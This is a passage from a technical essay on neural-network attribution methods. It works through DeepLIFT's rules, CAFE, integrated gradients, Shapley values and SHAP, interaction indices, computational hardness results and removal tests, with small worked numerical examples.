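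Maxima cause a similar problem. Ancona and colleagues note that the public DeepLIFT software used ordinary slopes for pooling layers, which give all the credit to the largest value. If two values change from (1, 0) to (2, 3), the maximum rises by 2, but the second value, now the largest, rises by 3, so the attribution is too large by 1. The 2016 version scales that value's multiplier down to 2/3, which reduces the attribution to the correct total of 2. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues still listed how to treat maxima as an open question.

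### Equivalent networks with different attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is this pair:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

If x1 is at least 1, then ReLU(x1) − 1 equals ReLU(x1 − 1), so the outputs are the same. If x1 is less than 1, neither outer pre-activation is positive, so both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), both networks output 1, but the attributions differ:

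| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) on A | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) on B | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients on either | 3/2 | −1/2 |

The difference comes from where the networks subtract the 1. A subtracts it in the outer neuron, whose average slope of 1/2 applies to both inputs. B subtracts it in an inner neuron that only x1 passes through. That neuron has an average slope of 2/3, and the outer neuron's slope is 1.

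Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, but their formula doesn't show it. They write, for single quantities, that Δf/Δg differs from (Δf/Δh) × (Δh/Δg), but Δh cancels, so the two sides are equal whenever Δh is nonzero. The chain rule for average slopes fails only when a neuron combines several inputs. The example and their conclusion are still correct.

They worry that a network with more weights than it needs could end up in either form after training, depending on its random starting point. Someone who only wants to describe how one network computes its output might accept different attributions for A and B. The difference is a more serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn about the data, because the random starting point could change the conclusion.

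### RevealCancel

Shrikumar and colleagues had their own complaint about the Rescale rule, which concerned the minimum of two inputs. A network can compute it as

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1. The ReLU's pre-activation and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. x1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while x2 contributes 1 through the ReLU. DeepLIFT therefore attributes the whole output to x2, the smaller input. Integrated gradients gives the same result, because x2 is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline, so the slope in x1 is always 0.

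But setting either input to 0 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the Rescale result misleading because x2 can only reduce the ReLU's output when x1 has raised it. They designed a second rule, RevealCancel, to account for this dependence.

RevealCancel separates the terms that raise a pre-activation from those that lower it. Let P be the sum of the positive changes, N the sum of the negative ones, and z′ the baseline pre-activation. The rule measures the effect of each sum with and without the other, and takes the average:

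effect of P = ½ [s(z′ + P) − s(z′)] + ½ [s(z′ + P + N) − s(z′ + N)]

effect of N = ½ [s(z′ + N) − s(z′)] + ½ [s(z′ + P + N) − s(z′ + P)]

The two effects add up to the total change in the neuron's output. The rule then divides the effect of P among the positive terms in proportion to their size, and does the same for N and the negative terms.

For the minimum at (3, 1), P is 3, N is −1 and z′ is 0. Adding P raises the ReLU's output by 3 if N is absent and by 2 if N is present, so its average effect is 2.5. Adding N has no effect if P is absent and lowers the output by 1 if P is present, so its average effect is −0.5. Subtracting these effects from the direct contributions gives x1 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x2 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

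Neither input produces any output alone here, so the whole output is a joint term. RevealCancel divides it equally, while the Rescale rule and integrated gradients give it all to the smaller input. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". I agree, because removing either input has the same effect on the output, but a small change affects the output only when it is made to the smaller input.

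RevealCancel leaves the attributions at (4/3, 2/3) for the threshold neuron and (1/2, 1/2) for the saturating neuron. Both inputs raise the pre-activation in the first neuron and lower it in the second, so one of the two sums is always empty. DeepLIFT's attribution rules do not match Shapley values in general, although *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of explanation methods in genetics, states that they do. For the threshold neuron, the Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2), the average of the two one-at-a-time splits, (1, 1) and (2, 0).

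RevealCancel can also spread noise. Consider ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) at (2, 1). The pre-activation rises from −1 to 0, so the output stays at 0, and the Rescale rule gives both inputs 0. For RevealCancel, P is 2 and N is −1. Without x2, x1 would have produced an output of 1, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets −0.5. If the neuron detects a pattern that the input resembles only slightly and by chance, these contributions are noise, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise using the Rescale rule. If x2 is a signal that blocks x1, the contributions are useful. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so the user has to choose a rule for each layer.

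### Inputs that cancel completely

Even RevealCancel can miss a conflict between inputs. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, use a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

At (1, 1), the inputs cancel in both pre-activations, so both gates are off and the output is 1. Changing either input to 0 would turn on one gate and lower the output to 0. Yet gradient times input, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and both versions of DeepLIFT attribute 0 to each input.

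RevealCancel gives x1 and x2 opposite contributions within each ReLU. In the first ReLU, x1 contributes 0.5 and x2 contributes −0.5. In the second, the signs are reversed, so each input's contributions cancel when the output layer combines them.

No refinement of the rule could fix this. The output is also 1 at the baseline (0, 0), so complete attributions must add up to 0. The network treats the two inputs identically, so any method that satisfies both completeness and symmetry must give each of them 0.

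CAFE, a method by Dejl and colleagues, avoids the problem by giving each input two scores, one for its positive effects and one for its negative effects. It carries these effects through the network separately, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the cancelled effects it keeps. At the highest setting, each input in this example gets +1 and −1, and the bias gets 1.

Cancellation can make attributions much larger than the output. For example, when the input to GELU(50x1 − 51x2) changes from a baseline of (1, 1) to (2, 2), the pre-activation falls from −1 to −2, and the output rises by only about 0.11, from −0.16 to −0.05. The Rescale rule multiplies each input's change to the pre-activation, 50 for x1 and −51 for x2, by the average slope of −0.11, which gives attributions of −5.66 and 5.77. RevealCancel gives 24.56 and −24.44, because x1 alone would have raised the output to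 49. The two rules give each input opposite signs, although both pairs of attributions add up to the same small change.

To test CAFE, Dejl and colleagues generated data in which some features switch off others, and derived the correct attributions from the rule that generated the data. For the smallest ReLU networks, the typical error was 0.35 for CAFE at its highest setting and 3.19 for the Rescale rule. They did not test RevealCancel, because the only available software required an outdated version of TensorFlow. On real data, they measured infidelity, the error in predicting how the score responds to changes in the inputs, and the improvement was smaller. For small changes, CAFE's best setting reduced infidelity from the Rescale rule's 13.60 to 11.64 on home-loan data, and made no difference on German credit data. The synthetic data contained the kind of conflict that CAFE was built to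 find, so the results on real data are a better guide to its usefulness.

### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on pictures and on simulated DNA. The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network that classified 99.2% of the MNIST test pictures correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by how much more each contributed to the original class than to the target class, and erased up to 157 of the highest-ranked, a fifth of the picture. They then measured how far the network's output had shifted toward the target class, using 1,000 pictures of the original digit.

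DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best among the methods Shrikumar and colleagues compared. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using 10 steps instead of 5 made little difference. They concluded that saturation and threshold jumps were uncommon on this task. Replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule in some layers made the results worse. The advantage therefore seems to have come from separating positive and negative contributions, and comparing with a baseline helped little by itself.

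The second test used generated DNA sequences of 200 bases, with up to three inserted copies of the motifs, or base patterns, that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting whether both were present. The baseline was the expected frequency of each base, such as 0.3 for A and 0.2 for C.

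A good method should give TAL1 motifs high attributions for the TAL1 task and low ones for the GATA1 task, with higher values for closer matches. For the task that requires both, it should give credit to both motifs, and more when they occur together. The simpler methods did well on part of this list:

- **Gradient times input** gave suddenly higher attributions once a match passed a certain strength, and hardly distinguished between stronger matches. This is the threshold jump in practice.
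- **Integrated gradients** and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule increased more gradually, but like gradient times input they occasionally missed TAL1 when the task required both motifs.
- **Guided backpropagation**, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, never missed TAL1 in that task when multiplied by the input. But it also gave TAL1 credit for the GATA1 task.

Using RevealCancel in the last hidden layer, a fully connected layer that combines the short patterns detected by the two convolutional layers, recovered the missed TAL1 motifs. Using it in every layer added noise, so the best combination kept the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers. This fits the two small examples, because the convolutional neurons often receive weak chance matches, while detecting both motifs is a logical AND.

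These results support RevealCancel on tasks with a known joint effect. They are weaker evidence for DeepLIFT in general, because its developers chose the tasks and because the Rescale rule alone failed in much the same ways as integrated gradients.

### Use in genomics in 2025 and 2026

DeepLIFT is still a standard tool for networks that take DNA sequences as input. *Position* (2026), which calls on genomics researchers to go beyond anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods, lists it among the most common attribution methods in the field. An alternative is in silico mutagenesis, which changes one base at a time and reruns the network.

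One reason to prefer DeepLIFT is that it takes less computation than changing each base in turn. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that reads 2,114 bases and predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins. Trying all three alternatives for every base would take 6,342 extra runs of the network. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass for each baseline, and the paper uses 20 baselines. Changing single bases can also miss a motif if another copy is enough to keep the output saturated.

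Each of the 20 baselines is a shuffled copy of the sequence that preserves how often each pair of neighboring bases occurs. *UniChrom*, which uses DeepLIFT to study contacts between distant parts of the genome, explains that shuffling destroys the motifs but keeps the overall composition, so the attributions should reflect the motifs alone. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* and *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* also use 20 shuffled copies.

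Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline value. About a quarter of the bases in a shuffled copy match the original by chance, but hardly any match in all 20 copies, so averaging over the copies also avoids this problem for nearly every base. Even so, *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* warns that the choice of baseline can significantly affect how accurate the attributions are.

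Attributions for single sequences are usually an intermediate step. A program called TF-MoDISco collects short stretches with high attributions from thousands of sequences and groups similar ones into motifs. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* combines DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to find the motifs of five proteins. Small errors in dividing credit between bases probably matter less here than in a single heatmap, because a motif has to recur in many sequences. But errors that occur whenever two motifs appear together won't average out.

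Pampari and colleagues used the procedure to find a fault in their own data. Their network predicts the total experimental signal in each region and how that signal is distributed over 1,000 positions. They computed attributions for both predictions in 30,000 accessible regions. The attributions for the total revealed the motifs of known regulatory proteins. Those for the distribution also revealed patterns that matched no such protein. These patterns resembled the sequences preferred by Tn5, the enzyme that cuts the DNA in the experiment, so the network had partly learned the enzyme's sequence preferences.

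They trained a small second network on inactive regions, so that it would learn only the enzyme's preferences, and then built it into ChromBPNet to account for those preferences. They checked this second network with DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. If any protein motifs appeared in its attributions, they excluded more of the active regions and trained it again.

*ETNet* applies DeepLIFT to a transformer that predicts interactions between enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Transformers multiply attention weights by other computed values, so DeepLIFT's attributions add up correctly only if the software has a suitable rule for products.

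Researchers can at least check whether a motif depends on one particular network. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* uses attributions similar to DeepLIFT's to compare motifs from networks trained on different parts of the data. It leaves out the motif of the protein Oct4, partly because that motif did not appear consistently across the networks.

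## Shapley values and joint terms

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use slopes to divide the score, while Shapley values need only the network's output with some inputs present and the others absent. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. In attribution, the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the change in score from the baseline. The outputs used to compute Shapley values also show how much of the score belongs to single inputs and how much only to groups.

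### Joint terms

For any group S of inputs, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in S take their actual values and the rest take their baseline values. With no inputs present, this is the baseline score, v(∅). The joint term of S, written m(S), adds and subtracts v over every group T that S contains, including the empty group and S itself:

m(S) = sum over T of (−1)^(number of inputs in S but not in T) × v(T)

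For a single input, m is the change in score from adding that input to the baseline. For two inputs it is the value of the four-point test:

m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

Here are the values for the two example neurons:

| Inputs present | Threshold neuron at (2, 1): v | Joint term | Saturating neuron at (1, 1): v | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
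| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The joint terms add up to each neuron's output, which is 2 for the threshold neuron and 1 for the saturating one. This holds for any score. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) notes that v(S) is the sum of the joint terms of all the groups inside S, if we count v(∅) as the term of the empty group.

This is because, in the sum of those joint terms, the copies of v(R) cancel for every group R smaller than S. There is one copy for each group T that contains R and lies inside S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of inputs beyond R and a minus sign if the number is odd. For any input in S but not in R, adding it to T or removing it from T flips the sign, so the copies cancel in pairs and only v(S) is left. When S contains all the inputs, the joint terms of the non-empty groups therefore add up to the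 score minus the baseline score.

So v is additive exactly when every joint term of two or more inputs is zero. If those terms are zero, v(S) is the baseline score plus one number for each input in S. Conversely, if v has that form, the baseline score and each input's number are added as often as they are subtracted in the joint term of any group of two or more inputs, so they cancel.

This tests only one point against one baseline. At (0.3, 0.4) the threshold neuron outputs 0 whichever inputs are present, so all its joint terms are zero there, although the neuron isn't additive. The score is additive as a function only if its joint terms are zero at every point.

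With more inputs, larger groups can have terms of their own. The two-layer example ReLU(x3 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)) at (2, 1, 3) has seven non-empty groups, but only three nonzero joint terms:

- x3 alone has a term of 3.
- x1 and x3 together have a term of −1, because x1 can lower the output only if x3 has raised it.
- All three inputs together have a term of −1, because x2 lowers the output only if x1 has already brought the first neuron to its threshold and x3 is present.

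### Shapley's rule

Shapley's rule divides each joint term equally among the inputs in its group:

Shapley value of input i = sum over groups T containing i of m(T) / (number of inputs in T)

In the threshold neuron, x1 gets 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 and x2 gets 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. In the saturating neuron, each input gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In the two-layer example, x1 gets −1/2 − 1/3 = −5/6, x2 gets −1/3, and x3 gets 3 − 1/2 − 1/3 = 13/6. These three values add up to the output, 1.

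Most papers write the rule as an average over orders. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and credit each input with the change it causes. With n inputs and |S| for the size of S, the average credit is

Shapley value of i = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the threshold neuron, x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 3/2. The two formulas agree because a joint term enters the score when the last member of its group arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. (DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule is the same average for two players, the sum of the positive changes and the sum of the negative ones.)

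Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms about v, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) lists as efficiency, anonymity, dummy and linearity. Efficiency is the same as completeness, and dummy and linearity mean the same as for integrated gradients, but apply to v instead of the network's formula. Anonymity means that relabelling the inputs relabels their shares in the same way, so inputs with the same effect on every group get equal shares.

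Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which uses joint terms. It starts with the simplest v, which is 1 if every input in a group T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives nothing to inputs outside T. The inputs in T are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally. Any v is a constant plus a weighted sum of these simple functions, with the joint terms as weights, so linearity extends the equal split to every v.

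### The same joint term, divided differently

For the threshold neuron at (2, 1), Shapley values assign 3/2 to x1 and 1/2 to x2, while integrated gradients assigns 4/3 and 2/3. Both splits add up to 2 and include in x1's share the 1 that x1 produces alone. They differ only in how they divide the joint term of 1. Shapley values split it equally, while integrated gradients assigns two thirds of it to x2.

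This doesn't contradict Shapley's uniqueness theorem, which covers only rules that depend on v alone. Integrated gradients also depends on the score at points between the baseline and the input. For example, the function x1/2 + x1x2/2 has the same four values of v at (2, 1) as the threshold neuron, so both have Shapley values 3/2 and 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 3/2 and 1/2 for this function but 4/3 and 2/3 for the neuron.

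Each method violates a property that seems reasonable. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists proportionality as a desirable property. The threshold neuron's Shapley values violate it because they are in the ratio 3 to 1, while the inputs are in the ratio 2 to 1. The paper also lists demand monotonicity, which requires that if increasing an input never lowers the score, increasing it doesn't lower its attribution.

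Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity on the minimum of two inputs. With a zero baseline, it attributes the whole output to the smaller input, so x1 gets 1 at (1, 2). If x1 rises to 3, the minimum rises to 2, but x1's attribution falls to 0. The Shapley value of x1 rises from 1/2 to 1. Shapley values always satisfy demand monotonicity when the baseline is fixed, because v(S) doesn't depend on x1 when S excludes it, so raising x1 can't reduce what it adds.

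*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) connects the two methods by cutting each input's change into small steps and applying Shapley's rule to the steps instead of the inputs. With one step per input this gives the equal split, and with more steps it approaches integrated gradients. For the threshold neuron, two steps per input are enough to divide the joint term into 1/3 and 2/3.

Belahcen and Mussard argue that equal splitting ignores which input makes an interaction possible and which only benefits from it later. On German credit data, their method changed the feature ranking in 12.3% of cases. In a heart disease example, it changed the sign of cholesterol's contribution, which they describe as correcting an error. But both splits add up to the same total, so the equal split is an error only if one already accepts that the path between the baseline and the input should matter.

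### SHAP and DeepLIFT

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. They observed that DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods all summarize a network by an additive function of on-off variables, one for each input. They then asked for three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** This is completeness under another name.
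- **Missingness.** An absent input gets zero.
- **Consistency.** If a network changes so that adding an input to any group has at least as large an effect as before, that input's attribution doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values have all three properties, and that Shapley's symmetry requirement is redundant. But a rule that always adds x1 before x2 also has them, and it splits the threshold neuron's output into 1 and 1. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected theorem that includes a restricted form of symmetry.

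DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness but does not always satisfy consistency. Lundberg and Lee show that it approximates Shapley values if its baseline is the average input, the inputs are independent and the network is close to linear. They also propose Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for each small component of a network, turns them into multipliers, and chains these backward as DeepLIFT does.

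Deep SHAP's attributions depend on what counts as a component. If the weighted sum and the ReLU are separate components, the ReLU has only one input, which gets the whole change in output. Deep SHAP then reduces to the Rescale rule and gives 4/3 and 2/3 for the threshold neuron. This neuron is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that Deep SHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline.

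Treating each whole neuron as a component fixes that case but not deeper networks. In the two-layer example, chaining the two neurons' Shapley values gives −3/4, −1/4 and 2, while the exact values are −5/6, −1/3 and 13/6. They differ because chaining treats the first neuron's output as a single player, so x1 and x2 always arrive together, whereas the exact average includes orders in which x3 arrives between them.

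### What replaces an absent input

The definition of v so far uses a fixed baseline for absent inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi compare this with two versions of v that average the score over replacement values from the data. Independent sampling, also called the marginal or interventional version, draws the replacements without regard to the inputs that are present. Conditional sampling draws them only from cases that match those inputs.

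These choices can change the explanation completely. Suppose the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (2, 1), equally often, and we explain the threshold neuron at (2, 1):

| Absent inputs | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values | Joint term of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Independent sampling | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
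| Conditional sampling | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |

Independent sampling runs the network on (2, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Conditional sampling avoids such combinations. But in these data each input determines the other, so knowing one is as informative as knowing both. The joint terms therefore become 1, 1 and −1, the same as for the saturating neuron, which makes a neuron that behaves like a logical AND look like an OR.

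Conditional sampling can also give credit to an input that the network doesn't use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a score that equals x1. In the data above, conditional sampling splits the credit for this score equally between x1 and x2, with a joint term of −1, even though the score is additive. Joint terms computed this way reflect relationships in the data as well as the network's formula, so they can't show whether the network is additive.

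Sundararajan and Najmi examined a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and found that conditional sampling gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They also point out that if every value in the case being explained is unique in the data, any one feature identifies the case, so all the features get equal attributions whatever the model does. Averaging over similar cases instead of exact matches reduces this problem, but the user has to decide how similar the cases must be.

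Attributions from a fixed baseline can depend on how the data are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model in which being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1. Using the average as the baseline removes this dependence, but compares each person with someone who is half male and half female. Independent sampling gives the same attributions as averaging the fixed-baseline attributions over many baselines from the data.

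Researchers disagree about whether an unused input should get credit. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that conditional sampling is fundamentally flawed when features are correlated. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the opposing view, that such credit usefully reveals indirect influence. A bank that has removed sex from a loan model might want to know whether other features still carry the same information. But crediting an unused input is wrong if the question is what the network computes from its inputs.

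Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling but suggested assuming independence to make the values easier to compute. Much of the popular software therefore uses independent sampling.

### Reporting the joint terms themselves

Shapley values do not show whether two inputs produce an output only together or whether either is enough alone. At (1, 1), the threshold neuron and the saturating neuron both output 1, and both have Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2. The threshold neuron has individual terms of 0 and 0 and a joint term of 1, while the saturating neuron has individual terms of 1 and 1 and a joint term of −1.

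One alternative is to report the joint terms without dividing them. With a fixed baseline, this gives an exact split that meets all three demands, provided that groups of inputs can have parts as well as single inputs. The terms add up to the score minus the baseline score, and each depends only on the inputs in its own group. They also predict the effect of every removal, because removing a set of inputs lowers the score by the sum of the terms that involve any of them. In the threshold neuron at (2, 1), removing x1 removes its own term of 1 and the joint term of 1, which gives the correct drop of 2.

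Giving every non-empty group of inputs its own term takes 2^n − 1 terms for n inputs, which is more than a million for twenty inputs. Some networks are designed to avoid this. For example, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add up functions of chosen groups of inputs.

For other networks, users can choose a compromise called an interaction index. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes indices that assign a number to every group of inputs up to a chosen size k. These numbers are the Shapley values when k = 1 and the joint terms when k equals the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and k = 2, there are 5,050 numbers. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) shows in a two-input example that the common indices of this kind return the joint terms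 unchanged.

With three inputs and k = 2, an index has to do something with the three-way term, and different indices do different things. The Shapley interaction index gives a pair its own joint term plus a fraction of the term of every larger group containing it. *GRALIS* (2026) writes the fraction as 1/(|T| − 1), where |T| is the size of the group. The Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2 leaves the single-input terms alone and divides each larger term equally among the pairs inside it. For the two-layer example at (2, 1, 3), they give:

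| Pair | Joint term | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| x1 and x3 | −1 | −3/2 | −4/3 |
| x2 and x3 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/3 |

The Shapley-Taylor numbers for the pairs add up to −2, and adding the single-input terms of 0, 0 and 3 gives the correct output, 1. The Shapley interaction index counts half of the three-way term in each of the three pairs, so its numbers don't add up to the output without a correction. x1 and x2 interact only when x3 is present, so that pair has no joint term, but both indices still give it a nonzero interaction.

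*SPEX* (2025) extends interaction explanations to language models. It uses Fourier coefficients, another complete description of v, and gives formulas that convert them into joint terms and several interaction indices.

### The cost of exact values

Computing Shapley values directly from either formula requires v for all 2^n groups. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, most software estimates the values. It can do this by sampling random orders, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

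Another method, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It fits an additive function to v, which must match v exactly when all the inputs are present and when none are. They derived weights for the other groups of inputs that make the coefficients of the best fit equal to the Shapley values. In the threshold neuron at (2, 1), x1 alone produces 1 and x2 alone produces 0, but the two coefficients must add up to 2. The best fit has coefficients of 3/2 and 1/2, each 1/2 higher than what that input produces alone. With many inputs, Kernel SHAP samples groups instead of using them all, so the result is an estimate.

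The structure of some models allows a faster exact computation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists linear models, decision trees and several others. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) maps which combinations of model and sampling method allow it. With a fixed baseline or independent sampling, the time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees grows only as a power of the problem's size. For decision trees with conditional sampling from a dataset, the paper lists the problem as NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general algorithm.

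Marzouk and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values is hard, even with a fixed baseline, for networks with sigmoid activations and for recurrent ReLU networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The proof uses weighted voting, where each voter has a number of votes and a motion passes if the votes in favor reach a quota. Deciding whether a given voter can ever change the outcome is known to be hard. If a network computes the outcome, with each input indicating whether one voter is in favor, a voter's Shapley value is positive exactly when that voter can change the outcome.

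The same argument works for a very small ReLU network. If s is the total number of votes in favor, then

ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q)

is 1 when s is at least q and 0 otherwise. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore hard in general even for two ReLU neurons in a single layer, if they have many inputs and the weights can be large.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, asked which features of a network's structure cause the difficulty. They studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, with independent sampling:

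- Limiting the number of layers doesn't help. The problem remains hard with a single hidden layer.
- If the width, or number of neurons per layer, is fixed, the time grows as a power of the number of inputs, but the power can increase with the width.
- If the threshold that each neuron's count of matching inputs must reach is also limited, the power no longer depends on the width. The time can still grow exponentially with the width.

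A neuron with weights of −1 and +1 only counts how many of its inputs match its weights. An algorithm can therefore go through the inputs one at a time and keep a running count for each neuron in the first layer, instead of listing every group of inputs. Width matters because the number of possible combinations of counts grows quickly with the number of neurons. These results don't carry over directly to ordinary networks, whose weights can take many more values.

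Hardness results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on Shapley values. The algorithm divides the groups into branches according to which inputs are present, and bounds the effect of adding an input across each branch. If the upper and lower bounds for a branch are equal, it doesn't need to examine the groups in that branch separately. This happens, for example, when the network is linear across the branch, because adding an input then has the same effect on every group. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the branch and repeats the calculation.

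On tabular data, the standard program that lists every group ran out of memory beyond 2^20 groups. The new algorithm found exact values for up to 2^25 groups, with a median time of 316 seconds for the largest problem. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, Boetius and colleagues divided a picture into 64 blocks, which form 2^64 groups. They got exact values in 34 seconds because very many groups had the same score. The number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty, because on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, the algorithm couldn't even find tight bounds.

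## What theorems and tests say about one number per input

Computing an attribution exactly doesn't help if one number per input can't answer the user's question. Several theorems establish limits on what such numbers can do, whichever method produces them, and experiments on trained networks give some idea of how much these limits matter in practice.

### Predicting every removal

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues defined, requires the attributions in every group of n inputs to add up to the drop in score from removing that group. With n = 1, each attribution must equal the drop from removing that input alone. For larger n, these single-input drops must add up to the drop from removing the whole group. An attribution method can meet all these requirements at every point only if the score is additive.

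The theorem in the paper covers only five methods (gradient times input, the epsilon rule, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and removing one input at a time), and it requires a linear model rather than an additive one. The proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two inputs for which the drops in output from removing each one separately don't add up to the drop from removing both. But |x1| + |x2| is a counterexample, because it is nonlinear and additive. If a network computes each absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), all five methods give |x1| to x1 and |x2| to x2, which correctly predicts the effect of every removal.

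Checking pairs at a single point can also miss a failure. Suppose the saturating neuron has three inputs:

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. It stays at 1 if we remove any one or two inputs, and drops to 0 only if we remove all three. Attributions of zero therefore satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 and fail only at n = 3. With a hundred such inputs, they would fail only at n = 100.

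### Removal tests on trained networks

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues tested how close the five methods came to satisfying Sensitivity-n. They used networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), large photographs (with the Inception V3 network) and film reviews (IMDB). They took 1,000 samples from each dataset and varied n from one to about 80% of the inputs. For each sample and each n, they set 100 random groups of n inputs to zero and computed the correlation between the sum of a group's attributions and the resulting change in score.

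Attributions found by removing one input at a time predict the effect of single removals perfectly by construction, but their correlation with the change in output fell steadily in every experiment as n, the number of inputs removed together, grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation to users who care about larger groups of inputs. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether an input raised or lowered the score.

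A picture of a 0 shows why the number of pixels removed together matters. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, while removing one pixel at a time did not. Removing a pixel meant setting it to zero, which turned empty pixels gray because values ran from −1 for background to 1 for pen strokes. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance, the ranking from single removals lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had lowered it more. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle mattered much while its neighbors were intact, but that removing several together did matter, as with the saturating neuron.

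The film reviews gave a very different result. One of the two networks was small, with a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons. All five methods agreed on it, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n, so each word contributed nearly the same amount whatever the other words were. A recurrent network trained on the same reviews had the same accuracy, 87.3%. A ReLU network can therefore be almost additive on its data, for some tasks without losing accuracy.

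These correlations are a weaker test than Sensitivity-n itself. Doubling every attribution doubles every predicted drop but leaves the correlation unchanged. A high correlation therefore shows that the attributions have roughly the right proportions, but not that their sums equal the actual drops in output.

Removing pixels can also change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in photographs and found that, for several methods, VGG-16's output changed about as much as when they blacked out random pixels. They blame the sharp edges around scattered black pixels, so they blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels instead.

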